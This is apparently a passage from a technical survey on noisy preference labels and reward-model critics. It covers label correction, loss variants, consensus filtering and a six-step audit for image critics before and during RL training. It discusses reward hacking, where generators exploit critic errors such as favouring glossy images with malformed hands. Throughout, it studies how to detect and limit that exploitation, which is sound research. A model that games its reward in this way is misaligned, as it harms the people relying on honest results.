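In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024), Wang, Zheng and colleagues tried correcting labels without human review. They sorted the training pairs in HH-RLHF by how strongly ten reward models agreed with the labels, divided the pairs into ten equal groups and trained a new reward model on each. Models trained on the two groups with the least agreement did worse than guessing on held-out pairs. Flipping the labels in those two groups clearly improved the models trained on them.

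That improvement doesn't prove that the original labels were wrong. The two groups contained the pairs that most contradicted the dataset's common pattern. Flipping their labels makes the pairs fit that pattern, which should raise accuracy on held-out labels from the same annotators even if the pattern is a shared bias. GPT-4's disagreement with most of the suspect labels is better evidence of errors. The ten models may also have missed some errors, because they were trained on the same labels they were used to check and could have memorised the wrong ones.

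Wang, Zheng and colleagues also used the improved reward models to train a language model with PPO and no KL penalty. With the ordinary reward model, the language model moved rapidly and erratically away from its starting point late in training. With the reward models that corrected or softened suspicious labels, it moved away steadily. GPT-4 Turbo judged the resulting replies to harmful prompts significantly better, while replies to ordinary requests improved less. A method that changed the required score gaps without correcting any labels also improved the replies to harmful prompts, so label correction can't explain the whole gain.

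Later methods make these decisions during training. *RIME* (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) studies simulated robots that learn from preferences between movements. Its method keeps a label if it is plausible under the reward model, flips it if it is extremely implausible, and leaves it out if it falls in between. Cheng and colleagues warn that mistakes accumulate, because each wrong decision affects the model used for the next one. They reduce the problem by training the reward model on a substitute task before training it on preferences. RIME beat earlier methods in their tests, but those tests mainly used labels flipped uniformly at random.

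PLC-DPO, published in August 2026, starts with ordinary DPO and gradually begins to treat some labels as reversed or tied. In one set of tests by Cho and colleagues, the full method beat ordinary DPO in 59% of comparisons. This fell to 52% without the option to reverse labels, and to 49% without the delay and the check on the method's confidence, so premature corrections removed the whole benefit.

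Even with these safeguards, the method is a poor way to count errors. With 5% of labels deliberately reversed, it gave 26.5% of its total weight to the possibility that labels were reversed. Some of the original labels were probably wrong too, but Cho and colleagues say that these weights guide training and aren't an audit of the data. They also acknowledge that the method can fail when the trained model and its reference model share a systematic error.

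### Changing the critic's loss

**Label smoothing** treats every label as slightly uncertain:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{LS}}=-(1-\alpha)\log\sigma(\Delta)-\alpha\log\sigma(-\Delta)$$

Here $\Delta$ is the labelled winner's score minus the loser's, and $\alpha$ is a small constant. With $\alpha=0.1$, the loss on a pair is lowest when the critic gives the labelled winner a probability of 0.9, or $\Delta \approx 2.2$. The loss rises if $\Delta$ grows beyond that, which discourages the critic from memorising a label with extreme confidence.

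Flipped labels shrink the learned gaps, and label smoothing shrinks them further instead of undoing the effect. For a true gap of 2 and 20% flips, the learned gap is 0.99, and smoothing with $\alpha=0.1$ reduces it to about 0.77.

Standard smoothing assumes that every label is equally likely to be wrong. Wang, Zheng and colleagues instead used ten models to identify suspect labels and smoothed only those. They tested this on HH-RLHF, whose natural labeling errors may follow patterns, though nobody knows exactly which labels are wrong. When Cho and colleagues trained language models without flipping any extra labels, a smoothed version of DPO did worse than ordinary DPO in 18 of 21 comparisons, each of one model on one benchmark.

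**A corrected loss** can remove the average effect of random flips if the developer knows the flip rate $\varepsilon$. Write $\ell(\Delta)=-\log\sigma(\Delta)$ for the ordinary loss. The corrected version is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{corr}}(\Delta)=\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(\Delta)-\varepsilon\,\ell(-\Delta)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

A label is right with probability $1-\varepsilon$, which gives $\mathcal{L}_{\text{corr}}(\Delta)$, and flipped with probability $\varepsilon$, which gives $\mathcal{L}_{\text{corr}}(-\Delta)$. In the average of the two, the terms with $\ell(-\Delta)$ cancel and leave

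$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)^2-\varepsilon^2}{1-2\varepsilon}\,\ell(\Delta)=\ell(\Delta)$$

With enough data, training on noisy labels is then equivalent to training on correct ones.

The correction becomes unstable as the flip rate approaches 50%, because the denominator approaches zero:

| Flip rate | Weight on the recorded label | Weight subtracted for the opposite label |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.13 | 0.13 |
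| 30% | 1.75 | 0.75 |
| 40% | 3 | 2 |
| 45% | 5.5 | 4.5 |
| 49% | 25.5 | 24.5 |

When 49% of the labels are wrong, the formula's result is a small difference between two very large quantities, so chance variation in the labels can overwhelm it. At exactly 50%, the labels contain no information and the formula is undefined.

Problems can arise at lower flip rates too. For a single pair, the corrected loss falls without limit as the gap grows. A large critic can therefore keep lowering its loss by memorising the recorded label with ever greater confidence, even if the label is wrong. Overestimating the flip rate has a similar effect. If the true gap is 2 and the flip rate is 10%, correcting for 20% implies a probability above 1, so no finite gap minimises the loss.

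The formula also assumes the same flip rate for every pair, so it can worsen errors that follow a pattern. In the earlier example, annotators flip 60% of the labels on pairs of a plain image and a glossy, faulty one. Correcting those labels for an average flip rate of 10% increases the glossy image's false lead from 0.31 to 0.39 points.

Pan and colleagues included F-correction, another method based on estimated error rates, in their flipped-label tests. It reduced the reward model's mean squared error only slightly, for example from 0.089 to 0.083 on PKU-SafeRLHF. Several methods that allow the error rate to vary between examples did better.

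**HPSv3's uncertainty-aware loss** lets the critic be less certain about some images than about others. For each image, the critic predicts a mean score $\mu$ and a spread $\sigma$, which define a bell curve $\mathcal{N}(\mu,\sigma)$ of possible scores. The probability that the first image is better is the average over both curves:

$$P(x_1\succ x_2\mid c)=\iint\text{sigmoid}(r_1-r_2)\,\mathcal{N}(r_1\mid\mu_1,\sigma_1)\,\mathcal{N}(r_2\mid\mu_2,\sigma_2)\,dr_1\,dr_2$$

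The sigmoid is the function $\sigma(z)$ in the earlier formulas. If the means differ by 2 and both spreads are zero, the probability is 0.88. If both spreads are 2, it falls to about 0.73. A label that contradicts the critic's ranking then adds 1.3 to the loss instead of 2.1, but a label that agrees adds 0.32 instead of 0.13. For these means, the wider spread lowers the average loss only if more than about 19% of labels contradict the ranking. The critic can therefore learn that labels on some kinds of image are inconsistent without moving those images' mean scores as far.

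Ma and colleagues compared this loss with an ordinary ranking loss, using the same critic architecture. Accuracy rose from 70.6% to 72.8% on Pick-a-Pic's test set, but by only 0.1 to 0.7 points on three other test sets. The larger gain is plausible because each Pick-a-Pic label is one person's choice. The comparison used existing labels without planted errors, so it doesn't show whether the loss corrects errors tied to a feature. In principle, it shouldn't correct the errors on the glossy images, because annotators nearly always pass them and the critic would therefore learn a high mean and a small spread.

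### When the errors depend on the image

In *Learning from Noisy Preferences*, Liu, Li and colleagues propose Semi-DPO, which targets the systematic noise that arises when one image in a pair is better in some qualities and worse in others. The method first trains the generator on pairs that pass a consensus filter, which it treats as clean. It then uses that generator to relabel the conflicting pairs, trains on the new labels and repeats the process. They report state-of-the-art results without extra human labels.

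The clean pairs may not contain enough information to relabel the others. If the image with better light always has the better hand too, the pairs can't show which quality matters more. The generator's new labels could then favour whichever quality it found easier to learn, perhaps the light. A better final score wouldn't show whether these labels match people's choices. The most direct test would be to ask people to judge a sample of the conflicting pairs, with time to weigh each quality.

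A small set of human labels can also correct errors in a larger set of model-written ones, as *DeDPO* proposes. The general idea is to compare the two kinds of label on the same pairs, measure how much the model's labels distort the loss, and subtract that distortion from the loss on the larger set. The model's errors need not be random. If the model favours glossy images, for example, the comparison reveals that bias, provided that the human-labelled pairs include enough glossy images and the people who labelled them don't share the bias.

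### Does consensus delete minority taste?

Several of these methods treat disagreement as a sign of error. The clearest example is SelectiveRM, by Pan and colleagues, which leaves out a chosen share of the training data, mainly labels that contradict those of similar replies. In their tests, it had the lowest mean squared error on all three language datasets. When they used its reward model to train a language model with GRPO, safety scores rose on three benchmarks, for example from 0.727 to 0.745 on HarmBench. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that the method may fail when wrong labels follow patterns similar to those of correct labels.

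Such filters can also remove honest choices. In the cat-girl pair, seven of 25 people preferred the image that most others rejected. Adaptive-DPO would try to reduce the influence of a label like theirs, and automatic flipping could make it record the opposite of their choice.

Removing minority labels also makes the majority's preference look stronger than it is. If 72% of people prefer one image to another, a critic trained on all their labels scores it 0.94 points higher. If a filter removes four fifths of the minority's labels, the remaining labels favour the same image 93% to 7%, and the gap grows to 2.6 points. Filtering a whole dataset this way could lead the critic to turn a mild preference for vivid colour into a strong reward for it.

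Dropping the whole pair distorts the data less because it removes the majority's labels as well as the minority's. HPSv3's 95% confidence filter appears to work this way for the newly annotated pairs. But the critic then learns little about images people disagree on, and it still has to score such images when it is used to train a generator.

For preferences, the simplest solution is to keep every vote and train the critic to predict the vote share, 0.72 in this example. This needs several votes per pair, and the critic's single score still favours the majority's image. The survey *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling* (2025) describes an approach that also serves the other 28%. A vision-language model summarises a user's taste from a few of their choices, and the generator trains with that summary as an extra input. This preserves unusual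 tastes, but it also learns from a user's mistaken choices if there are too few choices to average them out.

Automatic methods don't yet separate disputed pairs well from settled ones. Cho and colleagues tested PLC-DPO on MultiPref, a language dataset with several judgements per pair. The method gave a tie an average weight of 0.081 for pairs where annotators agreed and 0.090 for pairs where they were divided.

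The objection is weaker for a critic that only detects faults, because a sixth finger isn't a matter of taste. But if nine annotators overlook a tiny malformed hand and one zooms in and fails the image, a majority filter discards the only correct label. A developer could instead send the image to a specialist whenever any annotator reports a specific fault.

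## What should be checked before a critic becomes an online reward, and what must be watched afterwards?

Cleaner labels and a better loss still leave a critic with errors that its developer hasn't found. Developers usually judge a critic by its held-out accuracy, but that figure depends heavily on the test. Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues (2025), in *Multimodal RewardBench 2*, collected 1,000 pairs of images from generators such as GPT-Image-1, Imagen 4 and FLUX. Three annotators judged each pair without knowing which generator had made which image. After Hu and colleagues dropped the unclear cases, the annotators agreed with one another 95.3% of the time. The critics and general vision-language models did much worse:

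| Critic or model | Agreement with the annotators |
|---|---|
| ImageReward | 54.0% |
| HPS v2 | 54.7% |
| VQAScore | 58.3% |
| PickScore | 58.6% |
| UnifiedReward | 59.8% |
| HPSv3 | 60.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 64.1% |
| GPT-5 | 70.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.4% |

ImageReward and HPS v2 barely beat chance on the new pairs, where guessing scores 50% and the margin of error is about 3 points. Yet PickScore matches 70.5% of the labels in Pick-a-Pic's test set, and HPSv3 matches 76.9% of those in HPDv3's. Hu and colleagues suggest that the dedicated critics do badly on the new pairs because several learned from images made by much older generators.

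Hu and colleagues also made the benchmark harder by discarding pairs they call easy. Nine vision-language models judged every pair twice, once in each order, and a pair counted as easy if at least 90% of these verdicts agreed. No annotator had seen the pairs by then, so the discarded ones may include cases where nearly all the models made the same mistake, which a developer would particularly want to know about.

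Average accuracy can also overstate how well a critic will do in GRPO, which compares images made by one generator for one prompt. Gemini 3 Pro agreed with the annotators on 79.7% of pairs from two different generators, but only 70.4% of pairs from the same one. For Qwen3-VL-32B, the figures were 71.0% and 59.1%. Agreement also varied by type of prompt. According to the supplement to *Multimodal RewardBench 2*, it ranged across models from 47% to 66% on prompts from the WISE benchmark, and from 48% to 78.5% on prompts from RealUnify.

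Benchmark accuracy is still useful for shortlisting critics. Hu and colleagues had seven vision-language models pick the best of eight outputs, and those with higher benchmark accuracy tended to pick outputs that scored better on other tests (correlation above 0.8). However, those tests use automatic scores, and choosing among eight outputs exploits a critic far less than training does. In Lian and colleagues' video experiments, critics less than one point apart in accuracy produced clearly different generators.

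### Six checks, in order

A developer can work through the six checks below in order, fixing what each one finds before paying for the next. Together they take 190 hours of annotators' time, assuming three people per item and one minute per judgement. That comes to about $16,000 at the $85 an hour that Hu and colleagues paid their annotators, excluding computing costs.

| Check | Example size | Human time | Evidence that it helps |
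|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Relabel a random sample | 300 labels | 15 hours | Reasoned advice |
| 2. Relabel top-scoring images and suspect groups | 50 images from each of six groups | 15 hours | Reasoned advice |
| 3. Measure errors on the generator's own images | 1,000 images | 50 hours | Tested in training with code models only |
| 4. Test matched pairs | 100 pairs for each of four faults | 20 hours | Similar tests exist for image critics; their power to predict training results is untested |
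| 5. Run best-of-$n$ selection | 200 prompts, up to 800 selected images | 40 hours | Revealed over-optimisation in language models; reasoned advice for images |
| 6. Run a short pilot | 200 comparisons at each of five checkpoints | 50 hours | Tests training directly; the schedule is reasoned advice |

### 1. Relabel a random sample

The first check is to estimate the overall share of wrong labels. New annotators relabel a sample using the original instructions, without seeing the old label or the critic's score. If they overturn 24 of 300 labels, the estimated error rate is 8%, with a 95% interval of about 5.4% to 11.6%.

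That interval is too wide to reveal a small group of badly mislabelled images. In the toy example, glossy images made up 2% of the data and raised the share of wrong labels by only about 1.5 percentage points. Detecting that difference reliably would take two samples of nearly 7,000 labels each. A sample of 300 would contain about six glossy images, five of them wrongly labelled, but the reviewers would have no reason to connect the errors.

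The check also misses any mistake that the new annotators repeat. For personal choices such as those in Pick-a-Pic, the developer would have to ask the original users again.

### 2. Relabel the images that the critic scores highest

A generator moves towards whatever the critic scores highest, so wrong labels on the highest-scoring images matter more than wrong labels elsewhere. The developer runs the finished critic on the images it was trained on, takes the top 2% and has 50 of them relabelled. In the toy example, all 50 would be glossy, and reviewers who looked closely would overturn about 43 of the labels. Even with so few images, the 95% interval for the error rate would run from 74% to 93%.

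The developer should then check each suspect group separately. Reasonable candidates are saturated images, images with smooth skin, small hands or dramatic lighting, and batches from a single annotator or labelling model. Label auditing by model disagreement can suggest more groups. If reviewers find no errors among 50 images from a group, its true error rate could still be as high as about 6%.

This check can't find errors on kinds of image that the training data lacks, which may include heavily over-saturated ones.

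### 3. Measure the critic's errors on the generator's own images

A critic trained on correct labels can still misjudge a new generator's images, so it should be checked on images from the generator it will be used to train. That generator makes 1,000 images from the prompts planned for training, and people pass or fail each image without seeing the critic's score. Comparing their verdicts with the critic's gives the critic's false-positive and false-negative rates.

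The number of bad images in the test set limits how precisely the critic's false-positive rate can be estimated. If people fail 200 of 1,000 images and the critic passes 20 of those, its false-positive rate is 10%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 6.6% to 14.9%. The 20 images are worth examining, because a shared style or subject would suggest an error that the generator could exploit. Preference critics such as PickScore have no pass mark, so people can instead choose the better of two images for the same prompt and count how often the critic scores the worse one higher.

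Zhang's audit of code models before training was a comparable check. During training, the share of wrongly rewarded programs was 43.8 percentage points higher on the problems that the audit had flagged than on the others. The pattern held after controlling for problem difficulty. But the audit predicted where the errors would occur, not how much they would harm the final model.

An audit done before training can also go out of date. Gupta and Joshi found, for language models, that a checker's errors can shift as the model improves. A developer should therefore repeat the audit on later checkpoints, which are copies of the generator saved during training.

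### 4. Test pairs that differ only in the fault

When two images differ in colour, composition and anatomy, a critic can choose the correct one for reasons unrelated to the fault being tested. Matched pairs avoid this problem because their images differ only in that fault. One way to make such a pair is to take a clean image and redraw one hand with six fingers. Chen and colleagues similarly made training pairs by damaging regions of photographs.

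Parthasarathy, Collins and Stephenson (2026), in *What Makes a Good Generated Image?*, used a 3D model of the human body for tighter control. They rendered 50,000 bodies from a fixed camera, half with normal joint settings and half with distorted ones. People judged such distortions easily, but the vision-language models had much more difficulty with anatomy.

The same researchers show why a critic's overall agreement with people isn't enough. More than 40 AI researchers rated pairs of images from 14 generators on several qualities. GPT-4o's ratings correlated with theirs at 0.46 for overall quality, 0.40 for anatomy and 0.35 for artifacts. Raters often marked artifacts as "not relevant", so noisier human ratings may partly explain the lower correlation for artifacts. PickScore had the highest overall correlation, 0.50, but it gives only one score, so this comparison can't show how well it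 recognises faults. A matched-pair test can show this. Hong and colleagues used one and found that HPS did no better than chance at scoring clean images above faulty ones.

The test should record the size of each score gap as well as which image wins. Suppose a developer makes four versions of an image:

| Finish | Normal hand | Malformed hand |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Glossy | 0.92 | 0.82 |

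The critic scores the normal hand higher in both matched pairs, so its accuracy on them is perfect. But a glossy finish adds 0.12 to the score, while a malformed hand subtracts only 0.10. A glossy image with a malformed hand so outscores a plain image with a normal one, and a generator could raise its reward more by adding gloss than by fixing hands.

Editing leaves its own traces, and a critic may react to a blurred edge instead of the extra finger. As a control, the developer can redraw the same region without adding a fault and confirm that the score barely changes. The developer can also pair existing images. Burgess and colleagues used CLIP to pair similar images with opposite artifact labels. They used the pairs as examples for a vision-language model, but such pairs could also test a critic. They take less work to make than edited pairs but are less exactly matched.

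Matched pairs reveal only the faults that somebody thought to test. A generator may discover others.

### 5. Select the best of *n* images

Best-of-$n$ selection tests the critic under optimization pressure without changing the generator. The generator makes 64 images for each of 200 prompts. For each prompt, the developer selects the image with the highest critic score among the first 1, 4, 16 and 64. People then rate the selected images without knowing the scores or the value of $n$.

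For a fault that appears in 2% of images and always scores highest, the earlier formula $1-0.98^n$ gives:

| Images per prompt ($n$) | Chance of selecting the fault | Expected number among 200 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 4 |
| 4 | 8% | 16 |
| 16 | 28% | 55 |
| 64 | 73% | 145 |

A reviewer could miss four faulty images among 200, but not 145. With a sound critic, human ratings should improve or level off as $n$ grows. If the critic's score rises from $n=16$ to $n=64$ while human ratings fall, the critic is not ready to be an online reward. The developer can also see from the selected images what the critic overrates.

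Coste and colleagues saw over-optimisation in language models both under best-of-$n$ selection and in training. Zhang cites a later study, Zhou (2026), of language models trained against a model judge, in which best-of-$n$ selection reproduced the inflated scores without changing the models' weights. Nobody appears to have tested whether human ratings of images chosen by best-of-$n$ selection predict the outcome of training against an image critic.

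A critic can pass this test and still be unsafe. A fault that occurs in one in 10,000 images would appear only about once in the example's 12,800 images, but training can make it common. The KL divergence between the selected images and the generator's ordinary output is at most $\log 64-63/64\approx3.2$, while a long training run can move the generator further than that. Selection also can't reveal errors that a generator reaches only by following the critic's gradient, or a loss of variety across the generator's outputs.

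### 6. Run a short pilot with human ratings

The last check is a pilot run with the training algorithm, prompts and KL penalty planned for the full run. At several checkpoints, the generator makes images for the same 200 prompts, and people compare them with images it made before the pilot. The developer plots the new images' win rate beside the critic's score. With 200 comparisons, the margin of error is about 7 percentage points, so the pilot can detect a large decline in the win rate but not a small one.

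A pilot can easily be too short. *HPSv3++* (2026), a paper on updating HPSv3 for newer generators, reports a run in which FLUX was trained against the original HPSv3. After 200 steps, its score on GenEval, a benchmark for objects and their positions, had risen from 0.870 to 0.893, so a pilot that stopped there would have looked like a success. By step 500 the score had fallen to 0.825.

In that run, two other learned measures, HPS v2 and the Aesthetic Score, rose at every checkpoint, including those where GenEval was falling, so neither showed the decline.

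### When other critics stand in for people

Human ratings are expensive, so many studies use other learned critics to judge whether a generator has improved. *GRPO-Guard* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) plots the training reward beside a "gold score". As Flow-GRPO's reward kept rising, the gold score fell, and the images became less detailed, less varied and less faithful to the prompt.

This gold score combines HPS v2, ImageReward and UnifiedReward, according to the supplement to *GRPO-Guard*, and includes no human ratings. When the reward was for counting objects or drawing legible text, PickScore tracked image quality during training.

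For those two rewards, the composite is a reasonable measure. An object detector and a text reader don't assess most of what makes an image attractive, so a preference critic is unlikely to miss the same flaws. People also compared 100 pairs of images for each task and clearly preferred the overall quality of GRPO-Guard's images to the baseline's, which agrees with the composite.

The composite is weaker evidence when the reward is a preference critic. Its three critics, like PickScore, learned from human preferences, so they could reward the same flattering colours or overlook the same malformed hands. The supplement describes reward hacking under PickScore as relatively minor, which may be true, but its human comparisons don't cover the PickScore runs.

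Adding more critics helps less than their number suggests if they make the same mistakes. Gupta and Joshi report a study in which nine leading language-model judges together carried only about two effective votes. A standard formula for the number of independent votes is

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

where $n$ is the number of judges and $\rho$ is the average correlation between their errors. Nine judges carry two votes when $\rho$ is about 0.44. Three image critics with the same correlation would carry about 1.6 votes.

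A developer has good reason to stop training and inspect the images when a composite score falls, but can't conclude from a rise that the images have improved. The check is more independent of the reward if it uses a critic with a different target and different training data, such as an artifact detector to check a preference reward. Hu and colleagues consider Gemini 3 Pro a usable proxy for human evaluation, but conclude from its 20% to 26% disagreement with annotators that human evaluation is still essential.

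### Human audits and a stopping rule

The same comparisons should continue during the full run. *Pref-GRPO* reported severe over-saturation at around step 160, and the FLUX run declined most between steps 400 and 500, so an audit every 50 to 100 steps seems sensible for runs like these. Three additions make each audit more informative:

- People compare the current checkpoint with the best earlier one as well as with the untrained generator. A model can decline for a long time before it becomes worse than it was at the start.
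- Part of the sample consists of the images with the highest scores, where an exploit should appear first.
- For some prompts, people see eight images side by side and judge how much they vary.

Random images and top-scoring images need separate results, because a mixture would no longer measure average quality.

The developer should fix the stopping rule before training. One possible rule is to have people make 200 comparisons at each audit and raise an alarm if they prefer the current checkpoint to the best earlier one in 88 or fewer. If the two are equally good, each audit has about a 5% chance of a false alarm. Over ten independent audits, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 40%, so a single alarm shouldn't end the run. Two alarms in a row would occur by chance in only about 2% of such runs. If people prefer the current checkpoint only 40% of the time, each audit has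 about an 89% chance of raising the alarm. This rule is reasoned advice, and no published image experiment appears to have tested one like it.

Wang, Liang and colleagues warn that early stopping can end training while the generator could still improve. An alarm can instead pause the run so that the developer can return to the best checkpoint, examine the images that people rejected and repair the critic before continuing.

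Occasional human ratings are no substitute for fixing the critic. In Egashira and colleagues' arithmetic study, an exact checker had to replace the faulty one every second step to prevent the "python" collapse, and human raters can't judge images that often. Their ratings can show when to stop training, but between ratings the generator is still trained on the critic's errors.

Some automatic signals take almost no effort to record. GRPO's clipping rule compares how likely a generation step is under the updated generator and under the version that made the image, and it should limit an update when the ratio of the two moves too far from 1 in either direction. Wang, Liang and colleagues found that for flow models the average ratio falls below 1. In the runs described in the supplement, the share of ratios above the upper limit stayed at zero, so the rule never restrained the updates that made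 high-scoring images more likely. A developer can detect this problem by recording how often each limit applies.

GRPO-Guard rescales the ratio so that both limits work, and balances the updates across generation steps. On the text-drawing reward, it learned faster than Flow-GRPO with a KL penalty of 0.04 and reached a higher gold score. The method can delay reward hacking, but it does not correct the critic's errors.

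### Refreshing the critic on new images

If an audit finds new errors, developers can label some of the generator's latest images and retrain the critic. *HPSv3++* is the most direct recent attempt to keep an image critic current. It used Qwen-Image, a generator absent from HPSv3's training data, to make six images for each of about 185,000 prompts. Annotators picked the best and worst of the six, once for match to the prompt and once for aesthetic quality. As in GRPO, all six images came from the same generator. Picking only the best and worst avoids many near-ties but leaves the other four images unlabelled.

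The developers then filtered the labels with the vision-language model Qwen3-VL-32B and the old HPSv3, discarding a pair when both models disagreed with the annotator. They call this filter conservative, but it removed about 31% of the pairs. Some of the discarded labels were surely mistakes, but others may have been correct labels on images that both models misjudged, which the new critic needed to unlearn HPSv3's errors. The test pairs come from the same filtered dataset, so the new critic's accuracy on them (79.1% for aesthetics and 88.1% for match to the prompt) is probably too high.

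In the first of two training stages, the critic learned from the new labels. Whenever an update conflicted with HPSv3's original training data, the method removed the conflicting part of the update. This limits forgetting, but it could also preserve an old error if the original labels support it.

The second stage added about 54,000 groups of unlabelled images from generators of different strengths and from different points in reinforcement learning. The critic received the training step as an extra input and learned to spread its scores more widely within each group, especially late in training. The developers had noticed that the standard deviation of HPSv3's scores within a group fell from 1.07 to 0.82 as training progressed. They interpret this as a loss of discrimination, but they also say that the images became more alike, and an accurate critic should give similar images similar scores.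 Widening the spread doesn't make the ranking correct, and GRPO's rescaling cancels any change that multiplies every gap in a group by the same factor.

Twelve human annotators compared images from two versions of Qwen-Image for 100 prompts and preferred the version trained with HPSv3++ to the one trained with HPSv3 in 77.5% of comparisons. They did not compare either version with the untrained generator, so the study doesn't show whether training improved the images.

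The automatic scores are mixed. The CLIP score measures match to the prompt:

| Generator | Critic | GenEval at steps 0, 300 and 500 | CLIP score at steps 0, 300 and 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX | HPSv3 | 0.870, 0.880, 0.825 | 0.271, 0.271, 0.263 |
| FLUX | HPSv3++ | 0.870, 0.904, 0.903 | 0.271, 0.265, 0.246 |
| Qwen-Image | HPSv3 | 0.947, 0.964, 0.970 | 0.281, 0.279, 0.276 |
| Qwen-Image | HPSv3++ | 0.947, 0.976, 0.968 | 0.281, 0.281, 0.261 |

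The refreshed critic prevented the late fall in FLUX's GenEval score, but it made the CLIP score fall further for both generators. The paper also covers an older generator, SDXL, but its starting values on three of the four measures are identical to Qwen-Image's. This looks like a copying error, so SDXL's change from step 0 is unreliable.

*HPSv3++* acknowledges that both critics become more prone to reward hacking under aggressive training settings. With more conservative settings, the difference between the resulting images was harder to see. Refreshing the critic may therefore postpone the problem, and human audits need to continue after each update. The developer also has to keep a fixed set of human judgements that is never used to train the critic. Without it, there would be no way to tell whether a change in the score came from the new critic or from the generator.

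### Penalising only the doubtful scores

The KL penalty normally applies to every image. He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *GARDO*, apply the penalty only where the reward looks suspicious. They compare an image's rank under the reward with its rank under two other critics, the Aesthetic Score and ImageReward:

$$U(x)=w\big(r(x)\big)-\tfrac12\Big[w\big(r_1(x)\big)+w\big(r_2(x)\big)\Big]$$

Here $r$ is the reward used in training, $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the other two critics, and $w$ is the share of images in the batch that $x$ outscores. The penalty applies to the images with the highest $U$. He et al. found that penalising about 10% of the images was enough to prevent reward hacking in their experiments.

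Suppose a badly drawn sign beats 95% of the batch on a reward for legible text, but only 40% and 50% on the other two critics. Its $U$ is $0.95-0.45=0.50$, so it would probably receive the penalty. A glossy image with a malformed hand might beat 95% of the batch on HPS v2, 97% on the Aesthetic Score and 80% on ImageReward. Its $U$ is about 0.07, so it would probably avoid the penalty.

$U$ therefore measures disagreement between critics and misses errors they share. This seriously limits its use for artifacts, because the Aesthetic Score tended to score the faulty image higher in Hong and colleagues' test. The method should work best for narrow rewards such as text reading or object detection, where critics of general quality can detect flaws that the reward does not measure.

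GARDO also gives a larger advantage to images that are both good and unusual, to preserve variety, and periodically replaces the reference model with a recent copy of the generator. The paper illustrates the trade-off in penalty strength with a small artificial problem in which the best outputs form several separate clusters. The reward failed to rise under a strong ordinary penalty, and the model collapsed onto a few kinds of output under a weak one. The full method found all the high-reward clusters. For image generators, the paper reports less reward hacking and more variety across several rewards, including on measures that the training didn't use, without slower learning.

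Replacing the reference model also removes the fixed limit on drift, so an exploit that the penalty fails to prevent can grow with each replacement. A developer who uses this method should keep the original generator for the human comparisons, even after the penalty stops using it.
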